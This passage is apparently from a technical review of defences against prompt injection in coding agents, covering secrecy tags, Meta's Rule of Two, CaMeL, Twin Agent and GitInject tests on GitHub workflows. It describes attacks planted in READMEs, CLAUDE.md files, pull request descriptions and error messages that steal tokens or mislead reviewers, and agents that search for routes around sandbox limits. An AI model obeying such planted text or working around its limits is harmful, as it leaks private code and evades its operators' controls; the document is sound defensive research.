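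Limits on the type and number of writes did not stop the agent, which needed to post only one comment on the issue it was answering. The content filters look for things like web addresses and credentials, so they can miss a README written in ordinary prose. If the checking model ran, it approved the comment. That model is given the recorded requests and the workflow's instructions but not the live repositories, so it may have been unable to tell that the text was private.

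The separate job controlled the kind of write, but not where the text came from. GitHub acknowledges that this layer doesn't protect against mistakes in granting permissions, such as this workflow's broad read access.

Levi's team at Noma considers the flaw impossible to fix in code, but GitHub Next's secrecy rule could have stopped this leak. The rule gives data, agents and destinations sets of secrecy tags. Text from a private repository carries that repository's tag, and a public issue carries none. If *S* stands for a set of tags, the two conditions are:

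- To read an item, the agent must already hold all of its tags: *S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent).
- To write somewhere, the destination must have all of the agent's tags: *S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(destination).

The rule also blocks harmless comments. An agent that holds a private repository's tag couldn't thank a stranger for a bug report on a public issue, because the issue lacks that tag and the rule compares only tags, not wording.

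When GitHub Next described the system, the system tracked the movement of private data but didn't yet block leaks. GitHub may since have added some of this protection, as its notes on its tool gateway describe policies that restrict where agents can write.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October 2025, offers a simpler test for deciding what to take away from an agent. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces its three properties:

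- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

To avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of three abilities within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse such attacks: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. The workflow in GitLost had all three. Removing any one of them would have prevented the theft, for example by filtering out strangers' issues, withdrawing access to the private repositories, or showing the draft reply to a maintainer instead of posting it.

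The rule covers changing things as well as sending data out, so unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, it applies to a hijacked agent that deletes files.

Meta's diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which goes further than the rule itself. An agent that reads strangers' pull requests and can push to a public library may hold no private data, yet an attacker could use it to change code that many people install. This agent breaks the rule only if the team counts the library as a sensitive system.

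The limit to one session also matters because a team that checked each pass of OpenAI's two-pass workflow separately could have missed how Meged used one pass to steer the other.

### Six ways to isolate untrusted text

The Rule of Two doesn't say how to build an agent that reads strangers' text and still gets something done. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for this:

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
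|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
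| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. Another reads it but has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | The software removes text from the model's input once it has served its purpose | Influence the step that uses it |

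In the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model refers to the reading model's results only by name. For example, it can instruct the software to send the text stored as "summary" to a colleague, but it never receives that text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tried the six designs on ten applications and found that only the dual LLM fitted a general coding agent. Their version shows the coding model an outside library only as a strictly formatted list of its functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. A working attack would be hard to fit into such a list, but the model would also lose the library's explanations and examples, which programmers usually rely on. The researchers reasoned about these drawbacks but did not measure them.

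### A pull request review under CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes the "code, then execute" approach and adds labels that record where each value came from and who may read it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Applied to the developer who wants a review of a stranger's pull request on the public library, they would work roughly like this:

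1. The planning model receives the developer's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the pull request.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the pull request, asks a second, quarantined model to review it, and posts the result as a comment.
3. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the pull request and labels it with its source, which is untrusted, and its permitted readers, who are everyone because the repository is public.
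4. The quarantined model reads the changes, including the stranger's instruction to open a private file. It has no tools, so it can only return text.
5. The interpreter stores that text as the review, with labels based on the material behind it.
6. Before posting, the interpreter runs the policy for the comment tool. This is a small function that examines the call and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Here everyone may already read the material behind the review, so the policy allows the comment.

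The theft fails because the program has no step that opens a private file, and the stranger's text can't add one. This means no model has to recognize the instruction as hostile. CaMeL controls which actions take place and what data they use, but it doesn't ensure that the review is correct.

Suppose the developer also wants the change checked against the private product. Because the developer asked for this check, the planning model can include a step that reads the relevant private file. The review then draws on that file, so only people who can read the file are permitted to read the review. A policy against showing data to anyone but its permitted readers would stop the interpreter from posting the review publicly, but the developer could still read it privately.

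*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents CaMeL's policy checks as a complement to a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a normal message from one containing stolen data, but a CaMeL policy can check where the data came from.

### What CaMeL costs

The main test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, whose four groups of tasks cover office work, banking, travel and team messaging, but not software development. The June 2025 version of the CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version, from March, reported 67% for CaMeL.

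Later tests have found a much higher cost. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Kairos* (2026) ran it with its security policies switched on:

| Test | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL paper, June 2025 version | 84% | 77% |
| Hu and colleagues | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| *Kairos* | 87.0% | 40.4% |

A third rerun, in *SecureClaw* (2026), completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks with CaMeL. CaMeL protected well against attacks in all three reruns. None of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw* succeeded, and the attack success rates were 0.0% for Hu and colleagues and 0.4% in *Kairos*. However, all three papers were promoting competing defences, so the researchers had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. For example, Hu and colleagues gave the planning model three attempts to write a working program instead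 of ten, and they note that the original paper reported about 35% task completion with ten.

The policies seem to cause much of the drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with policy checks completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, because the rules made many of the tasks impossible. The problem isn't specific to CaMeL's code, since TypeGuard, a different system with similar rules, completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on.

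The penalty for planning in advance may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested an extension of CaMeL without any policies and found that the penalty generally fell with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. The penalty from policies may fall more slowly, because a better planner writes better programs but the policies still block the same data flows.

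### Checking plans and connecting agents

CaMeL normally detects a policy violation only when the program reaches the forbidden step, perhaps after many model calls. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks some of the rules before the program starts. It maps every path the program could take and uses a model checker, a tool that systematically searches such maps for violations.

For example, one plan reads messages from a channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends a message to that address. A rule might require the recipient of every direct message to come from a trusted source. An attacker could have written the address in the channel, so a checker would reject the plan. CaMeLoT describes the path that broke the rule to the planning model, which can try to write a better program. It treats loops cautiously and may block some safe plans. Rules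 about who may read a particular value can still be checked only when the program runs, so the review based on a private file would be blocked only when the program tried to post it.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but coding products increasingly have one agent hand parts of a task to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

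The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so that the receiving planner never reads the data. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the new method. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks targeted the handover between agents. An attacker who knows how the agents are connected would presumably target it.

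### Why coding is hard to plan in advance

Untrusted data can affect which branch a CaMeL program takes, but nothing the program reads can add a new step. That suits a task like "send today's schedule to my boss". When a developer asks an agent to find out why a test fails, neither the developer nor the planning model knows the steps in advance. The agent has to choose each step based on what the previous one revealed. It might run the test, read the error, open the file the error mentions, and discover that the cause is in a library it hadn't considered.

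A planning model could allow for this with a general step, such as "open whichever files the quarantined model names". An attacker's text could then influence which files the program opens. Labels might still keep those files' contents from leaking, but the attacker would have some control over what the agent does.

Code is also hard to isolate. If the quarantined model writes the fix, hostile text may have influenced code that somebody will run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked coding agent can write a dangerous web request into the code instead of making the request itself. A sandbox and a careful reviewer are still necessary even if the planning model never sees hostile text.

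*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) builds on the dual LLM design by letting the reading model pass restricted kinds of data to the acting model. For instance, the reading model might choose one of five listed files. An attacker could make it choose the wrong file but couldn't pass a sentence to the acting model. Hu and colleagues argue that such fixed formats are hard to design for long tasks, because nobody knows in advance what information the acting model will need.

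Their own design, Twin Agent, allows short free text. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted bug report and sends hints of at most 100 characters to a Safe Agent, which can edit the code and run commands but can't read the report. This relies on their observation that recent models usually give in only to long attacks. A detector also checks each hint. The researchers tested it with GPT-5.2 on 232 real bugs from SWE-bench, a set of GitHub issues, after adding instructions to create or delete a file:

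| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation, with no messages between the models | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

Strict separation fixed no bugs, which is unsurprising because the model that wrote the fix never learned what the bug was. This result doesn't show how CaMeL would do, since Hu and colleagues didn't run it on these tasks. Twin Agent fixed about three more bugs than the undefended agent, which is too small a difference to matter, and it cost roughly twice as much to run.

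Hu and colleagues then wrote attacks specifically for Twin Agent. These took over the Explore Agent every time and got harmful hints past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks. In 11 tasks (4.7%), the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's instruction. It did so in none of 55 reruns of those tasks, so the failures were partly chance, but an attacker who can keep opening issues can keep trying until an attack succeeds. The researchers state that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee, unlike CaMeL, which guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps.

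Twin Agent also treats the repository as trusted. The Safe Agent reads the project's files and the output of its own commands directly, so text from a hostile README or library could reach it without first being reduced to a short hint. In a stranger's pull request, the code under review is itself untrusted, and a Safe Agent that couldn't read it would have to review the change from 100-character hints.

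## What each restriction costs in usefulness

The strict separation that Hu and colleagues tested stopped every attack, but the agent fixed none of the bugs. An agent that does nothing is safe, so an attack rate means little without a measure of how much work the agent still completes. Researchers usually run harmless tasks and attacks under the same settings and report the share of each that succeeded. If a vendor tests safety with the network off and usefulness with it on, the results don't show how safe and useful the agent is under the same setting.

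### Protecting an automatic reviewer

Isbarov and colleagues made this comparison on live GitHub jobs with GitInject, their system for attacking real workflows. The harmless set had five code reviews, such as spotting a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and checking whether the documentation still matched the code. The hostile set had the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request. Four tried to steal a credential, four tried to make the reviewer overlook a security flaw, and one used a very long description to run up the owner's bill. The team ran everything five times under each protection. The results count tasks and attacks, not runs:

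| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Not leaving the token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Removing Markdown files, which include instruction files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Those three combined | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Refusing outside authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| The three combined, plus refusing outside authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
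| Not letting the agent merge changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

Setting `persist-credentials` to false, a one-line change to GitHub's standard copying step, keeps the token off the disk. With nothing saved, three of the four attempted credential thefts failed. The fourth targeted Google's model key, which was never in the copy because it sits in the memory of the program that launched the agent's command. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the change for every repository that uses this step, with or without an AI agent. All five harmless tasks were reviews, so the table doesn't measure how the change affects jobs that need the saved token later, for example to push a commit.

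Restricting the agent's tools took away the shell commands that all four thefts relied on. It did not prevent the misled reviews, because a reviewer can leave something out without using a shell. It also broke the one harmless task that needed a shell.

Removing Markdown files deletes a stranger's CLAUDE.md before the harness can load it, so all six attacks that used instruction files failed. It did not stop the other three, which were in the pull request description. It also prevents the reviewer from reading legitimate changes to the documentation.

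Isbarov and colleagues don't name the tasks that broke. Restricting tools broke one task, removing Markdown files broke one, and doing both broke only one, so the same task probably broke each time. The documentation check seems the most likely one.

Anthropic has since adopted a less restrictive version of the same idea. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an attack in which a stranger's pull request brought its own MCP settings. Since version 1.0.74, Claude Code's GitHub step restores those settings and the `.claude` folder from the branch that the pull request targets. The owner's configuration therefore loads instead of the stranger's, which should reduce usefulness much less than deleting the files. The entry doesn't list a CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder among the restored files, so the change may not cover GitInject's attacks.

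Refusing outside authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. A hostile instruction file that somebody had already merged would still load. The loss of one task in five depends just as much on the test set, since outsiders can't use the assistant at all under this filter.

The last row looks like a pure loss only because the table measures just whether an attack reached its original goal. An agent that can't merge may still publish a credential or miss a flaw, but it can't put the flawed change into the project by itself. For a widely used library, that may be the most valuable protection.

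Isbarov and colleagues kept the model originally assigned to each attack, and some newer models had resisted most of the same attacks, so the top row doesn't mean that today's agents fall for every attack.

The sample is also so small that one failure among the five harmless tasks moves the score by 20 percentage points. The team chose both the tasks and the attacks by hand and presents the fractions only as coverage of those sets. Even if the sets were random samples, four successes in five tasks would be compatible with a true completion rate from 38% to 96% (95% Wilson interval), and no successes in nine attacks would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 30%. The reasons why each attack failed or survived are more dependable than the scores.

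### A choice for a public project

Suppose the company with the public library receives 50 pull requests a month from outsiders and wants an agent to review each one. A filter that refuses outside authors would block all of those reviews. On the company's private repositories, where every author is an employee, the same filter would barely reduce the agent's usefulness.

Combining the three cheaper measures is the baseline that Isbarov and colleagues recommend for this situation. The agent would still review all 50, although it couldn't run the tests or read changed documentation. Two attacks would remain:

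- **A misled review.** A stranger's description could persuade the reviewer to pass over a flaw. The company can live with this if a person still reads the code before merging, but not if a clean review triggers an automatic merge.
- **A larger bill.** On Opus 4.7, a maximum-length description cost the owner $1.11 when the agent complied and 32 cents when it refused. A hundred of them would cost between $32 and $111. A limit on length would help but would also turn away some long, honest descriptions.

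The company could instead have a maintainer approve each run, which GitHub can enforce. If the maintainer says no, the agent never starts, and no attack in the table can work. At two minutes per request, this would take 100 minutes a month. But once a run is approved, the agent reads the stranger's text as before, including any hidden comment the maintainer missed. Isbarov and colleagues don't report a success rate for approval, and any rate would depend mostly on how carefully the maintainer looks.

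Either way, I expect most projects in this position to want the three measures that reduce usefulness the least, since they also limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

### Where simulated attacks go wrong

The simulators that Isbarov and colleagues compared with live GitHub jobs missed most or all of the attacks that worked in the live jobs. A team that tests its settings in a simulator because it can't attack its own live pipeline could therefore miss real attacks. AgentDojo, the best of the simulators, missed 71%, but that figure is based on only 14 successful attacks, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 45% to 88%.

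Conversely, AgentDojo rated as successful 8 of the 55 attacks that had failed on live jobs. The simulator didn't reproduce GitHub's limits, which on live jobs had either kept a secret out of the agent's reach or blocked the connection needed to send it out.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. The other two simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, matched the live results 80% of the time, compared with 74% for AgentDojo. They scored higher because they predicted that every attack would fail, and 55 of the 69 did.

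These errors could lead a team to choose the wrong protection. In the live tests, keeping the token off the disk was the only change that improved security without reducing usefulness. It would seem to achieve nothing in a simulation, because a simulated machine has no saved token to steal.

One of the team's own attacks, suggested by Claude Sonnet 4.5, hid an instruction in a test's error message, where an agent that repairs failed builds would read it. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code. From an outsider's account, the job never started because the workflow checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case, which no simulator would have shown. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

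### What tighter limits do to ordinary work

GitInject's five reviews provide little evidence about longer programming tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pairings of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It compared an agent with administrator rights and an open network to a strictly limited one that ran as an ordinary user, could change files only in its workspace and a few other folders, and could reach only 205 approved domains.

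Every pairing completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, but in very different proportions:

| Model | Fall in tasks completed | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1 points | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.0 points | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.3 points | 21% |

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. Six required the agent to write to a protected location, and one needed a file from a site that wasn't on the allowlist. On the other 82, the average completion rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the allowlist and the protected system files together lowered it by another 1.8 points. Many developers already run agents under an ordinary account, and for them 1.8 points may be a better estimate of the loss.

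The agents rarely gave up when they hit a restriction. They looked for a way around it, often by building a tool from source, and then ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. Davidovich and colleagues ran one compiling task 100 times under each setting. The success rate hardly changed, but the typical cost nearly tripled.

The losses were also concentrated in tasks that needed a different solution under the strict limits. Completion fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on those 32 tasks, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 whose standard solution still worked. A team could therefore learn a good deal about the likely loss by running its usual installation and build steps under the proposed limits before applying those limits to an agent.

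The study measured lost usefulness but not protection, and even its strictest setting was fairly loose for a company worried about private code. The agent could read any file its account had access to, and the approved domains included GitHub, where a hijacked agent could publish what it had read. Closing those gaps would probably reduce usefulness further. CaMeL, which tracks where data may go, roughly halved the number of completed tasks in two outside reruns.

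### Working without the network

Network refusals were the most common kind in that study, affecting 500 of 2,051 audited runs, compared with 283 for administrator rights and 158 for files. An agent that was refused once usually met about ten refusals, because it kept trying other servers. When agents couldn't reach the main archive for the statistics language R, for example, they tried its mirrors until they found the package in an approved Ubuntu repository.

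*DoGBench* (2026) tested how well agents update user documentation without internet access. It examined 683 runs on tasks that no agent had solved. In 73 of them the agent tried to use the network, mostly to install packages or run checking tools, but only 10 needed outside information to produce a correct answer. This is a favorable case for working offline, because a benchmark supplies the materials for each task in advance. A developer trying an unfamiliar project has to download its packages first.

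Comparing scores with the network on and off can make the network look more useful than it is. Many benchmarks take their tasks from public projects, so an agent with internet access can look up the published solution, which wouldn't exist for a company's new private feature. In an early online trial of *DoGBench*, 26 of 85 runs looked up the solution. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that 312 of 439 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models did so, but only 4 of 445 with Claude models. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the solution, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network, though differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap. The researchers threw out the online results and blocked the network instead of relying on instructions in the prompt.

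### Interruptions, speed and money

Sandboxes can also save time, because an agent that can't do much harm doesn't have to ask for permission as often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. When the sandboxed agents did stop, it was usually to ask for internet access.

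Both figures come from the companies that make the products, and neither company explains how it counted. The figures also measure different things, so they don't show that Claude Code's sandbox works better than Cursor's. Claude Code used to ask before most commands, which left more prompts to remove. The fall in interruptions that Trębacz and colleagues reported for Auto-review calls for the same caution because it comes from OpenAI's internal use.

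If the 84% reduction holds elsewhere, a session that would have had 60 prompts would have about 10. That could make the remaining prompts more useful, since the testers in Anthropic's later study caught dangerous commands far more often early in a session than after 50 prompts.

Fewer prompts don't always mean less work, however. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds supervising an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who set standing rules in advance saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who approved every action. But they didn't reliably spend less time overall, including time writing the rules, and they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior. Most of their rules told the agent to ask for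 approval. Developers using a sandbox may behave differently, but the result is a reason to measure time and mistakes as well as prompts.

Automatic reviewers avoid some of the interruptions but cost more to run. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that the reviewing model read about 6,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per action in Codex's command-line program, and between 30,000 and 180,000 in Claude Code. At Opus 4.7's price of $5 per million tokens, each Claude Code review would cost between 15 and 90 cents, although a cheaper reviewing model or a discount for repeated text would lower that. The test used only six actions, all harmless.

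Sandboxes make agents less useful partly because the agents don't understand the limits. Cursor's agents at first kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the harness to explain which limit had caused the failure, and Haugland reports that the agents recovered much better and scored significantly higher on the company's own tests. Davidovich and colleagues' agents saw only ordinary system errors, so a harness that explained the limits might have reduced the losses they measured.

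Developers can avoid all these losses in usefulness by turning the protection off. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who grow frustrated with Codex's default limits and switch to full access, where the sandbox blocks nothing. At Cursor, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox in February 2026, three months after the company began introducing it.
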